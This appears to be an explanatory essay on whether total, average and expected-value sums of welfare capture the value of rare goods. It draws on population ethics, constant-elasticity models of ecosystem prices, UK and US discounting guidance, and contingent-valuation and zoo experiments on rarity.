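# Whether sums and averages of welfare can capture the value of scarce goods

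## What is being claimed about sums of welfare and scarce goods?

In ethics and economics, aggregation means combining many values into a single figure used to rank outcomes. A health service aggregates when it picks the treatment with the most benefit per pound, and so does a utilitarian who adds up happiness. They usually combine amounts of welfare, which is how well a being's life goes for that being. Critics say that sums and averages of welfare fail to capture the value of rare things, such as the last animals of a species, the paintings of a dead master, or a language with two speakers left. They argue that nothing can make up for the loss of the last one, whereas another ordinary thing can make up for the loss of an ordinary thing.

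This complaint runs together several objections that have little to do with each other. Pulling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Three ways to score an outcome

An objective is a rule that scores outcomes so that someone can choose between them. Two of the simplest objectives look at welfare alone. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that compare populations of different sizes, writes |X| for the number of people in outcome X and X̄ for their average welfare. The two rules are then:

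Total welfare: V(X) = |X| × X̄

Average welfare: V(X) = X̄

Ten people at welfare 8 have a total of 80 and an average of 8. Twenty people at welfare 5 have a total of 100 and an average of 5. The larger population therefore ranks higher by total welfare but lower by average welfare. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, total and average welfare rank them the same way.

The third objective, expected value, deals with uncertainty. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an introductory online textbook, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The long shot has the higher expected value because it saves 100 lives in expectation, compared with 75 for the safer option. Calculating expected value requires a separate way to value each outcome, so it is not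 an alternative to totals and averages. Outcomes could be valued by total welfare or by a rule that also gives weight to forests or languages.

Sums of welfare rest on two separate commitments. Welfarism is the view that only facts about welfare make an outcome better or worse. Aggregationism, as *Types of Utilitarianism* defines it, is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, so that improving five lives by some amount is five times better than improving one by that amount. Someone can use a sum of welfare without being a welfarist. Greaves notes that the literature on populations nearly always describes outcomes by welfare alone, but that this is compatible with other things, such as shared culture, mattering independently. It assumes only that such things can stay fixed while welfare varies. That assumption often fails for scarce goods, since the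 outcomes being compared may differ in whether a piece of shared culture survives.

### Scarce, rare, unique, endangered

A good is scarce when people want more of it than there is. Water in a drought is scarce even if a city has millions of litres. A good is rare when few of its kind exist, whether or not anyone wants them. Roughly 650 Stradivarius instruments survive, according to Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, so they are rare, and they are also scarce. Bradford also gives the example of a toothbrush that comes out of a faulty machine curled like a corkscrew, which is rarer than a Stradivarius but not scarce.

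Uniqueness is the limiting case of rarity, where there is just one, as with the British Guiana 1¢ Magenta stamp. Bradford adds the condition that the other members of the kind must resemble each other. Every snowflake is different, so there is no norm for any of them to stand out from, and it makes no sense to call a snowflake rare. Rarity also depends on which kind one has in mind. James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, points out that every species is one of a kind, so no species is rarer than another, though individual Javan rhinos are rare.

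Endangerment is the risk that the kind will disappear. It usually accompanies rarity but can occur without it. In 2017 the conservation body IUCN classed five once-widespread North American ash species as critically endangered on its Red List of threatened species because of an invasive beetle. BGCI's *Plant Species Going Into The Red On The IUCN Red List* concluded from this that even some of the most common species are at risk.

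Philosophers have used the corpse plant, the giant-flowered *Amorphophallus titanum* of Sumatra, as an example of something rare but not endangered. James takes the example from a 2004 book. It no longer works because the plant now counts as endangered. Murrell, Diaz-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Using pedigree tracking of the ex situ metacollection of Amorphophallus titanum (Araceae)*, report an estimated 1,000 individuals left in the wild, with one recent estimate of only 162. Stradivarius violins are a better example. Nobody can make another, but musicians still play them and carry them in taxis, and there is no obvious threat to all 650 at once.

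### Kinds of value

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has as a means to something else. James's example of instrumental value is a bus ticket, which was worth having only because it proved a right to travel.

Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, depends only on a thing's non-relational properties, those it has regardless of its relations to anything else. Many philosophers use the phrase more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2004) gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as equivalent, and Bradford uses "intrinsic value" for what is here called final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) argues that a thing can have final value without having it intrinsically. For example, a dress may be valuable for its own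 sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, which is a relational property. The distinction matters for rarity because rarity is also relational. A rhino becomes rarer when other rhinos die, even if the rhino itself does not change. If rarity gives things value, that value cannot be intrinsic in the strict sense, though it might still be final.

Contributive value is the value a part adds to a whole, as a missing volume does to a set of books. The volume is part of the complete set, not a means to it in the way that a ticket is a means of getting onto a bus.

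Marginal value is the change in total value when one item is added or lost. It often depends on how many there are already: Greaves mentions the intuition that an extra person matters more if only ten others will ever live than if 100 billion will. (Greaves calls the value an extra person adds to the world "contributive value", which is marginal value under another name.)

Separability is the condition that whatever is the same in two outcomes has no bearing on which is better. Total welfare satisfies this condition, since an extra person at welfare 5 adds 5, whoever else exists. Average welfare violates it, since the effect of adding that person depends on how well off the others are. If nine others are at welfare 4, the average rises from 4 to 4.1, but if they are at welfare 6, it falls from 6 to 5.9. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, frame the underlying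 issue as whether the overall value of a world is just the sum of what each valuable thing in it contributes. There are formal results on how much follows from answering yes and on what one must give up to answer no.

### One case, three complaints

Suppose a charitable fund can pay for only one of two projects. The first would restore 100 hours of recordings left by the last two speakers of a language, who have died. The recordings are on decaying tape, and there are no copies. Restoring them would benefit 500 people, mostly descendants, by one unit of welfare each. The second project would fit hearing aids for 2,000 people, who would also gain one unit each. The restoration has an 80% chance of working, and the hearing aids have a 90% chance. If either project fails, it brings no benefit.

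If both projects succeed, the hearing aids rank higher on total welfare, by 2,000 to 500. They also rank higher on average welfare, since the same people exist either way. Expected total welfare is also higher for the hearing aids, by 1,800 to 400.

The equal gains per person are deliberate. One well-known objection to aggregation is that no number of mild headaches adds up to a death, so small benefits to many people should not outweigh a large benefit to one. That objection concerns the size of people's claims and would apply even if nothing were rare. It does not apply to the fund, because everybody has one unit at stake. Anyone who still feels that the tapes should take priority must have another reason, and there are at least three possibilities.

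**The sum counts the wrong things.** According to this complaint, the survival of the recordings is good beyond what anyone gains from them. Welfarism, as *Types of Utilitarianism* states it, is the view that environmental and aesthetic values matter only insofar as they contribute to someone's well-being. Suppose nobody will ever play the tapes, and no one's life goes better because they exist. A welfarist has to say that the tapes add nothing, so someone who thinks they still make the world a little better has rejected welfarism.

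The fund can accept the complaint and still use addition by including final value in the sum. It could credit the recordings with 2,000 units of final value on top of the 500 units of welfare. Restoration would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 2,500 = 2,000, which is more than the 1,800 for the hearing aids. The difficulty is justifying the 2,000 units of final value, since with 1,700 the expected value would be only 1,760 and the money would go to the hearing aids.

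**The sum combines things wrongly.** This objection is to adding up value item by item. Suppose the fund reaches its 2,000 by valuing the recordings at 20 units an hour, then learns that a university holds another 2,400 hours of the same language, which are safe whatever the fund does. With a fixed value per hour, the fund's recordings still count for 2,000 and restoration still wins, which seems mistaken.

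Suppose instead that n hours of a language are worth 200√n units, a curve chosen only because it flattens out. If no other recordings exist, the 100 hours are worth 200 × 10 = 2,000, as before. Added to 2,400 other hours, they are worth 200 × (√2,500 − √2,400), or about 202. Sensitivity to rarity therefore lowers the value of the 2,401st hour as well as raising the value of the last recordings. With the welfare figures unchanged, the expected value of restoration drops to 0.8 × 702, or about 562, and the hearing aids are clearly better. The university's collection is the same in both outcomes, yet it determines which is better, so separability fails.

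This complaint does not by itself count against sums of *welfare*, however, because they add up people's gains from the tapes. If listeners gain less from the 2,401st hour than from the first, the total is correspondingly smaller. The complaint has force against a welfare sum only if value still depends on what else exists after everyone's gains are counted. James offers a possible example, which James calls speculative. When a man dies, the world as he experienced it is lost, but the loss is partly offset if his widow shares many of its meanings. If he was the last of his people, nobody remains who knows that a nightjar's call is bad luck, and the loss is worse. James supposes that the loss is bad impersonally, whether or not it is bad for the man himself. Its size depends on who else is left, so a person-by-person sum would miss it.

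Rejecting item-by-item addition is also not enough, because a rule can be non-additive in a way unrelated to rare goods. Average welfare, for example, is not separable, but it too counts the university's tapes only through what people gain from them.

**Maximizing the sum is the wrong response to value.** This objection applies whatever goods the fund counts and whatever formula it uses. A donor offers to pay for a new archive of songs and stories in a thriving language, on condition that the old tapes are thrown away. By the fund's accounting, the new archive is worth 2,600 and the old one 2,500. If the only proper response to value is to bring about more of it, the fund should accept and have no regrets.

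Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, makes the same point with an invented headline announcing that the Sistine Chapel has been destroyed. Even if new and more impressive art restored the quantity of value in the world, there would still be reason to mourn. Bradford argues that this is because some valuable things call for people to preserve, respect and cherish them, not merely to promote value. The paper assumes that irreplaceable value exists and tries to explain what it is, so it gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a related attitude, "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something of greater value would replace it.

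This complaint does not depend on which things have value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, observes that ideal utilitarians, who count beauty among the goods, still seem committed to destroying beautiful works whenever that makes way for somewhat better ones. They accept that welfare is not the only good, but still think the right response to value is to promote it. Someone could also hold that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse, and still think it wrong to end one worthwhile life in order to start a happier one. According to Nebel, classical utilitarians believe that morality can require such a replacement.

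The preserving response cannot apply to everything of value. Nebel points out that nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it, so a defender of the response must explain why tapes differ from pleasures. Even where the response applies, a reason to keep something can be outweighed. The fund might be right to refuse the donor's new archive, which is only slightly better than the tapes, and also right to let the tapes rot so that 2,000 people can hear.

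## How much of the value of scarcity does a sum of welfare already count?

A sum of welfare can value some wetlands, or some hours of tape, more than others, since people may gain less from one more when they already have plenty. Sums of welfare therefore already count much of what critics find missing, or would if the people calculating them described welfare correctly. Economists have worked out a fairly simple way to do this for nature, and a few governments use a version of it. How much of the value of scarcity it captures depends mostly on how well other goods can replace the scarce one.

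### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that water is cheap although nobody can live without it, while diamonds are expensive although hardly anyone needs them. Economists resolved the puzzle about a century later by separating the total value of a good from its marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. Suppose the first bucket of water a day is worth 1,000 units of welfare to someone because it keeps them alive, the second is worth 100, the third 10 and the fourth 1. Four buckets are worth 1,111 in total, but a person who has four and swaps one for a diamond worth 50 gives up only 1 unit and gains 49 overall. In a drought that leaves them a single bucket, they would give up 1,000 units in the same swap.

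Prices follow marginal value, which works for small changes but is badly wrong for large ones. Someone who valued all four buckets of water at the value of the fourth would get a total of 4 instead of 1,111.

Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more of a good a person has, the less an extra unit adds to their welfare. A sum of welfare is already sensitive to scarcity, because the total falls by 1 when the person loses the fourth bucket and by 1,000 when they lose their last remaining one.

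Governments rely on the same idea when they compare benefits at different dates. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the UK government's manual for appraising public spending (the Green Book), assumes that each 1% rise in people's consumption lowers the welfare they get from an extra pound by 1%. The Treasury expected consumption to grow by 2% a year, so an extra pound would add 2% less welfare each year. That accounted for 2 percentage points of the 3.5% a year by which officials then discounted future benefits. They discounted health benefits by only 1.5% a year, reasoning that an extra year of life adds no less welfare as people get richer.

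If a year of life adds the same welfare as before while a pound adds 2% less each year, the value of a year of life in pounds rises by 2% a year. The Treasury was in effect already letting the price of one good rise because its supply could not keep up with everything else. Nature looks like a similar case, because people can't produce more ancient woodland as they get richer, the way they can produce more televisions.

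### A welfare function for two goods

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay, relative price*, set out the standard way to make this precise. A person's welfare, U, depends on two things: C, the market goods they consume, and E, the services they get from ecosystems, such as clean water or a landscape to walk in. The constant-elasticity function combines them like this:

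U = [αC^s + (1 − α)E^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight on market goods is α, a number between 0 and 1, and nature gets the remaining weight. C and E are each raised to the power s, so further units of one usually add less and less to U while the other stays fixed. The outer exponent, 1/s, offsets s when both goods grow in proportion, so doubling both C and E doubles U.

How this function values scarcity depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If nature became 1% more expensive relative to market goods, a person free to choose their mix would raise the ratio of C to E by σ%, so a high σ means they switch easily. As σ approaches infinity, the two goods become perfect substitutes and the function becomes αC + (1 − α)E. The same amount of consumption then always makes up for a lost unit of nature, however little nature remains. At σ = 1 the function becomes C^α × E^(1 − α).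 As σ approaches zero, the goods become like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

The function gives a price for nature even though nobody sells it. A small extra amount of C adds αC^(−1/σ) × U^(1/σ) to welfare per unit, and a small extra amount of E adds (1 − α)E^(−1/σ) × U^(1/σ). Dividing the second by the first gives the amount of consumption that a person would give up for one more unit of nature:

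p = [(1 − α)/α] × (C/E)^(1/σ)

This is their marginal willingness to pay, which rises when C grows and when E shrinks. Because the weights at the front do not change over time, the yearly growth rate of p is 1/σ times the difference between the growth rates of C and E.

Hardly anyone could observe σ directly, but there is a way round this. If E stays the same and a person's consumption rises by 1%, the formula makes p rise by 1/σ%. Economists call that percentage the income elasticity of willingness to pay, written ξ, and they can estimate it by comparing what richer and poorer people would pay. Putting ξ in place of 1/σ gives the relative price rule:

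growth in the value of E = ξ × (growth of C − growth of E)

Suppose a wood provides benefits worth £100 this year. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the wood stays as it is and ξ is 1, the same benefits will be worth about £269 in 50 years. If woods like it are also disappearing at 1% a year, the value of those that remain will grow by 3% a year, and the benefits will be worth about £438.

### Estimates of the rule

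Most official guidance implicitly sets ξ at zero, according to *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). That would mean that people's willingness to pay for nature never rises with income and that market goods are perfect substitutes for nature. The paper proposes 1 as the new default, so that values rise in line with income even where ecosystems are stable.

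They then calculate how this changes present value, the sum of all future benefits after discounting. For an ecosystem that neither grows nor shrinks, with incomes rising by 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%, the present value of a century of benefits rises by 131%. The yearly rise in value cancels the discounting, so 100 years of benefits count as 100 years' worth, rather than about 43 without the adjustment.

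The increase is larger for things in decline. Projecting past trends forward, Drupp and colleagues find that present values rise by more than 140% for services that decline as fast as the world's forests, more than 180% for those that match an index of threatened species, and more than 1,200% for those that match the Living Planet Index, which tracks biodiversity. To get the last figure, a service would have to shrink by about 2.8% a year. Only 6% would be left after a century, so the estimate depends heavily on how the function behaves when supplies are very low.

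The best evidence on ξ comes from the meta-analysis by Drupp, Turk and others. They screened 2,174 published articles for contingent valuation studies, which ask people what they would pay for some change in the environment. They kept 396 studies that reported both average willingness to pay and average income, giving 735 pairs of figures. The central estimate of ξ is about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, people with twice the income would pay about 52% more for the same improvement, which is a smaller share of their income.

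Drupp and colleagues combine this with estimates of how fast economies are growing and ecosystems are declining, and conclude that the relative price of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year. The figure for forests is 1.3%, mainly because forest area is shrinking more slowly. Applying the forest figure to the World Bank's accounts of national wealth raises the value of forests' services other than timber by about 40% over a 100-year horizon, with an interval from 20% to 65%.

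The *Science* article therefore proposes a higher value of ξ than the surveys support. It justifies a value of 1 as lying between the survey estimates, which run from about 0.4 to 0.8, and the judgments of experts, some of whom have used values as high as 2. A value of 1 also matches how governments already treat travel time and the risk of death. That is a reasonable case for a default, but with ξ at 0.6, the same calculation raises the present value of a stable ecosystem by about 59% instead of 131%.

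Adding up what people would pay is not quite the same as adding up their welfare, because a pound means more to someone poor. Governments can correct for this with welfare weights. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend counting a pound for one person about 2.4 times as much as a pound for someone with twice the income. Without such a correction, a wood that poor people use would look less valuable than an identical wood that rich people use.

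### Which governments apply it

The Netherlands has the clearest version of this adjustment. Drupp and colleagues report that, under Dutch guidance, the value of all ecosystem services rises by default by 1% a year relative to other prices, with departures allowed, for instance where a service has no substitute. The 1% comes from an earlier estimate for biodiversity alone, which drew on only 46 surveys. Canada and the Asian Development Bank use general rules of thumb, either raising environmental values over time or discounting them less. The UK's environment department used to raise its estimates of the health damage from pollution by 2% a year, but this adjustment was for health, not ecosystems.

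British officials have been discussing a general rule for about a decade. Freeman and Groom (2016) advised the Office for National Statistics to raise the values in its environmental accounts, because nature was becoming relatively scarcer and other goods could not easily replace it. The Treasury then considered a lower discount rate for environmental benefits, but decided in its *Environmental Discount Rate Review Conclusion* (2021) to account for scarcity by adjusting prices instead. In the constant-elasticity model the two methods give the same answer, because the gap between the two discount rates equals the growth rate of the relative price of environmental goods. Adjusting prices has the practical advantage of letting everyone keep using one discount rate.

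In June 2026 Freeman and Groom completed an independent review of discounting for the Treasury. They recommended that the value of ecosystem services rise by default at the same rate as income, which amounts to setting ξ at 1. They noted that some departments already made relative price corrections but the central guidance needed updating. By November the government had cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, and according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Those totals don't show whether the ecosystem default is now in force.

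The price rule matters more than the cut in the discount rate for anything whose value grows with income. For example, an ecosystem benefit that arrives in 30 years and is worth £100 at today's prices had a present value of about £36 at the old discount rate and has one of about £41 at the new rate. If its price also rises by 1.5% a year, the review's assumed rate of consumption growth, its present value is about £64.

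The United States has moved in the other direction. In February 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies analyse regulations, published its first general guide to valuing ecosystems, *Guidance for Assessing Changes in Environmental and Ecosystem Services in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2024). The guide placed no new requirements on agencies, as E&E News reported. The office wrote it to fit with two circulars on cost-benefit analysis that it had revised in November 2023. In April 2025 the office's new director withdrew one of those revisions and restored the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

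Some discount rates have also risen. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency changed the instructions for one of its air pollution tools, replacing a default rate of 2% with rates of 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth $55 today at 2% and $13 at 7%.

Even a good rule for raising prices needs a price to start from, and often there isn't one. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of ecosystem services among the many kinds of climate damage that its estimates leave out. A loss left out of the estimates counts as zero, and raising its price by 2% a year leaves it at zero.

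### Losing all of it

The price rule applies only to small changes. Critics of aggregation usually have large ones in mind, such as the loss of the last forest, and valuing those requires the whole function. Suppose market goods and nature have equal weight (α = 0.5) and a person starts with C = 1 and E = 1, so U = 1. If some or all of E disappeared, how much consumption would they need to be as well off as before?

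At ξ = 0.6, σ is 5/3 and the exponent s is 0.4. If a person loses all ecosystem services (E = 0), they are as well off as before when 0.5 × C^0.4 = 1, which requires consumption C to be 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times its original level. An economy growing at 2% a year reaches that level of consumption in 88 years.

At ξ = 2, the top of the range that experts have used, σ is 0.5 and the function becomes U = 2/(1/C + 1/E). If E falls to 0.1, U stays below 0.2 however large C becomes. No amount of consumption restores the old level, even though a tenth of nature remains.

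The table gives the consumption needed for different losses, as a multiple of the starting level.

| Share of E left | ξ = 0.6 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.72 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 3.25 | 10 | No amount is enough |
| 1% | 4.60 | 100 | No amount is enough |
| None | 5.66 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Even the first column gives scarcity considerable weight. Making up for the loss of the first 1% of E takes an extra 0.01 units of consumption, while making up for the loss of the final 1% takes an extra 1.05, over 100 times as much. So a sum of welfare need not treat the last unit of something like any other. The critic's stronger claim, that nothing can make up for the last unit, is false in the first column and true in the other two.

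The total in the first column is finite even though, at ξ = 0.6, the price of nature rises without limit as E approaches zero. The explanation is the same as for water and diamonds. Each further unit lost is worth more than the one before, but there is less and less left to lose, and the price rises too slowly to make the total infinite. At ξ = 1 and above, it rises fast enough to do so. The default proposed in *Science* is therefore exactly on the boundary. It was chosen as a practical rule for how fast prices should rise, but as a literal description of welfare it also implies that no amount of consumption could compensate for the complete loss of ecosystem services.

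Small differences in ξ matter a lot. With equal weights, making up for total loss takes 2^(1/(1 − ξ)) times the original consumption. The confidence interval in the meta-analysis, 0.5 to 0.7, gives 4 to 10 times. Its estimates for separate kinds of service range from about 0.4, for water purification and waste treatment, to 0.9, for spiritual and religious values. If each is treated in turn as the only scarce good, these give about 3 times and 1,024 times. It seems strange that water purification should be the easiest service to live without. Perhaps people were pricing modest improvements that a treatment plant could also deliver, in which case they were valuing something like the fourth bucket.

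The weights matter too. If nature has a weight of 10% instead of 50%, then at ξ = 0.6 a 30% rise in consumption makes up for losing all of nature. Growth of 2% a year would produce that rise in about 13 years. Few people would find that believable. At ξ = 2, though, the smaller weight makes little difference, and no amount of consumption can make up for cutting E to a tenth.

The answer therefore depends on how replaceable nature is when hardly any is left, and the surveys cannot settle that because their respondents still have ecosystems to live in. The surveys measure how willingness to pay varies with income, and inferring from this what happens as E runs out requires assuming a constant elasticity. Data on a modest loss would reveal little. In the first row of the table, compensating for the loss of a fifth of nature takes 23%, 25% or 33% more consumption, depending on the function, and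 noisy survey data could be consistent with all three figures.

The elasticity is unlikely to be constant over the whole range. When there are plenty of parks, a gym or a garden can replace one of them fairly well, but we can infer little from this about what could replace the last source of clean water. If substitution gets harder as supplies dwindle, estimates from ordinary conditions will understate how bad total loss would be. The calculation also assumes that C could keep growing with E at zero. Drupp and Hänsel's group point out that ecosystems supply inputs for market goods as well as benefits that people enjoy directly. An economy that lost all its ecosystems would therefore be unlikely to produce 5.7 times as much of anything.

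Freeman and Groom make exceptions to their default for this sort of reason. Where something that matters to people's wellbeing is irreplaceable or has no substitute among consumption goods, they want the Treasury to value it differently, for example by calculating the price needed to meet a fixed target. For extinction and other irreversible losses, they suggest real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open.

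Another problem is that E is a single quantity. If an ancient wood disappears and a new one provides the same measured services, E stays the same and the function shows no loss. An economist who thinks people would mind the difference can enter the two woods as separate goods with their own elasticity. This would describe people's welfare better and would still be a sum of welfare, but it needs data that in most cases nobody has.

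### Value that is nobody's welfare

E affects the total only through U, which is always some person's welfare, and better data would not change that. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines a proposal's social value by its effects on people who live in the UK. The American guidance dealt with "contributions to human welfare from the environment or ecosystems", as quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *OMB Finalized Guidance on Quantifying Ecosystem Services* (2024). The *Science* article briefly mentions nature's intrinsic value and then turns to the benefits that people receive.

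These calculations leave out the welfare of animals, so they don't include a rhino's suffering unless a human minds it. This is because officials count only human welfare, and a utilitarian can correct it by adding the rhino's welfare to the total.

Value that does not consist in anyone's welfare is harder to include. Economists can partly include it, because people will pay to know that a species exists even if they never expect to see it. Drupp and colleagues count this among the benefits of ecosystems, though it is disputed whether surveys measure such attachments reliably. But suppose a species of beetle dies out before anyone discovers it, and its disappearance makes no difference to any person, any other animal or the rest of the forest. Nobody's welfare changes, so the beetle's price is zero whatever the values of σ and α, and no extra consumption is needed to make up for its loss.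 Someone who thinks the world is still slightly worse without the beetle cannot express that by choosing a different elasticity, and would have to credit the beetle with final value, as the charitable fund could with its tapes.

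## Do people's preferences for rare things measure what those things are worth?

Anyone who adds up welfare needs a figure for how much each person gains or loses. For bread, they can use the price. Nobody sells the survival of a beetle species or a language, so economists usually ask people what they would pay for it. The answers vary with things that have little to do with what would be lost, so it is hard to know what the total measures.

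### Paying for something one will never see

Existence value is what a person would give up so that something continues to exist, apart from any use they might make of it. John Krutilla brought the idea into economics in his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered". According to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), economists mostly remember the paper for its list of reasons why people value the environment, one of which is that they may enjoy the existence of a unique landscape. Krutilla argued that preserving such a place is part of many people's real income. Damming a canyon therefore reduces those people's real income even if they would never have visited it.

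Market prices tend to leave out this cost. Suppose a collector would pay $1 million for the last specimen of some animal, and 10 million households would each pay 50 cents to keep it alive. Together the households would pay $5 million, but a hunter sells the animal to the collector because no one has a practical way to collect 50 cents from each household. Krutilla (1967) warned in a magazine article that preserving places of extraordinary beauty can raise problems that neither markets nor governments are well equipped to handle.

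Whether the $5 million belongs in a sum of welfare depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists of pleasant experiences, the animal's survival benefits only those who enjoy knowing about it. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a household that wanted the animal to survive is better off while the animal survives, even if the household never hears of it again. Existence value fits most easily into a sum of preference satisfaction, which ranks outcomes by how fully people get what they want and how much they want it.

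### Asking for a price

To estimate existence value, researchers usually run a contingent valuation survey. They describe the thing, the threat to it, a way of protecting it and how people would pay, for instance through higher taxes. They then ask each person either for the most they would pay or whether they would pay a given amount. The method is the same for heritage. The charitable fund could describe its decaying tapes to a sample of households and ask what extra tax they would pay to restore them. If the average was £2 and the country had a million households, the estimated value of the restoration would be £2 million, even if hardly anyone planned to listen to the tapes.

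In the best-known test of the method, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*) asked 1,205 shoppers at two Georgia malls how much they would pay for wire nets to keep waterfowl from dying in distant oil-waste ponds. Some were told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. That works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and 0.04 cents in the last.

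Exxon paid for this research after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the authorities to use such a survey in claiming damages. Exxon's funding is a reason for caution, but the study had a simple design, and its results made such surveys harder to defend in court. In a companion survey about oil spills, the answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people said yes, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered that much or more.

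In the bird survey, 17% of respondents gave no number, and 8% answered zero for reasons that the researchers classed as protests. Some thought that the oil companies should pay, for example, and others could not settle on an amount. The researchers left these people out of the averages, whether they doubted that nets would work or objected to pricing wildlife.

A person who would not trade a rare thing for anything is hard to include in a sum. Asked what they would pay to keep it, they cannot offer more than they have. Asked how much compensation they would accept for losing it, they may say that no amount is enough, and one such answer among a million makes the total infinite. Leaving these people out keeps the total finite, but assumes that they value the thing about as much as the average person who named an amount.

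### How defenders of surveys reply

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, accepts that surveys can produce answers that don't depend on quantity, but argues that careful design usually prevents this. The bird survey was a short questionnaire that people filled in at a shopping mall. It described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone thinking in percentages could reasonably have judged the three benefits to be small and about equal.

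When Carson reanalysed the answers without the most extreme ones, the amounts did rise with the share of birds saved. The fitted line rises from about $47 for saving almost none of the population to about $64 for saving 2% of it. The effect is real but small for a hundredfold increase in birds, and Carson concedes that the study should probably still count as evidence of insensitivity.

Other surveys do better. Carson counts more than 30 tests that put different quantities to separate groups, and argues that critics had overlooked most of them. Even in another Exxon-funded study, people offered an average of $29 to protect one large wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57 on a list. That is less than three times as much money for about ten times as much land. Diminishing marginal utility could explain some of that gap, since people may care less about the fiftieth wilderness than the first.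 But economic theory only requires that more of a good thing should not be worth less, so a survey can pass this test and still be a poor guide to how much more the larger amount is worth.

An expert panel set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration discussed the bird study in its 1993 report. According to the 2010 reissue of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, the panel required future surveys of this kind to test whether answers change with the size of the injury. The reissue also describes three experiments with deer-hunting permits, in which survey answers differed from real payments by 25%, 33% and 0%. But hunters know roughly what a day's hunting is worth to them, and there is no similar sale to check the value of a bird that people will never see.

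Recent evidence is mostly about income. In the meta-analysis by Drupp and colleagues, which supplies a figure for the relative price rule, people with higher incomes said they would pay more, so the answers are not random. However, people who set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes would produce the same pattern without considering the number of birds.

In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch similarly argued that people answering these surveys are buying the "moral satisfaction" of contributing. Carson replies that motives don't matter to an economist as long as people would really pay. That is a fair reply if the question is how much money a programme could raise. But it doesn't show what the birds are worth, because someone who would get the same satisfaction from giving $25 to any good cause has revealed very little about the value of birds.

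### The same animal under two labels

In *Fatal attraction*, the ecologists Angulo, Deves and colleagues (2009) ran six experiments at a Paris zoo, watching what people did instead of asking them hypothetical questions. In one, visitors passed two tanks of very similar frogs, with signs labelling one species rare and the other common. The researchers regularly swapped the signs. Visitors spent an average of 17 seconds looking at the "rare" frogs and 14 at the "common" ones. When the tanks were empty, they searched for about 12 seconds for a rare frog and 6 for a common one.

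People also put up with more to see something rare. A sign on a closed door advertised an animal on one of four floors, with the same photograph of a chipmunk whether the sign read "rare" or "common". When it read "rare", 70% of visitors tried the door, compared with 43% when it read "common". To see a rare species, 47% walked through a water sprinkler, compared with 19% for a common one, and 19% agreed to pay an extra €1 to €8, compared with 6% for a common one. Visitors also stole about 30 seeds a day from a jar marked as a rare plant and 18 from an identical jar marked as a common one.

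Angulo and Courchamp (2009), in *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time*, offered 2,560 website visitors a choice between a slideshow of rare animals and one of common animals. Neither slideshow ever opened. Of the people who tried once, 60% chose the rare animals, as did 67% of those who kept trying the same slideshow. But people who tried both were evenly split on which they tried first, and people who made only one attempt waited longer if they had chosen the common animals. The researchers suggest that people may save the best until last, but they did not test this.

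These experiments show that the word "rare" attracts people, but not necessarily that people value rarity itself. Parisians can see a common animal some other day, so it makes sense for them to climb the stairs for one they may never have another chance to see. They could be responding to the ordinary scarcity of an experience, as they would to having only one bucket of water. The slideshow visitors, who knew nothing about the animals except the label, may have been curious.

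In *Less is more*, Gault, Meinard and Courchamp (2008) offered 316 guests at luxury receptions in Paris two bowls of caviar from the same can, one labelled as coming from a rare species of sturgeon and the other from a common one. Before tasting, 57% of guests said they would prefer the rare caviar and nobody chose the common one. After tasting, 60% preferred the "rare" caviar, 26% preferred the "common" one and 14% had no preference. On average, guests rated the taste of the "rare" caviar 15.0 out of 20 and the "common" one 13.4. Supermarket customers also leaned towards the rare label, but the difference in their ratings was not statistically significant.

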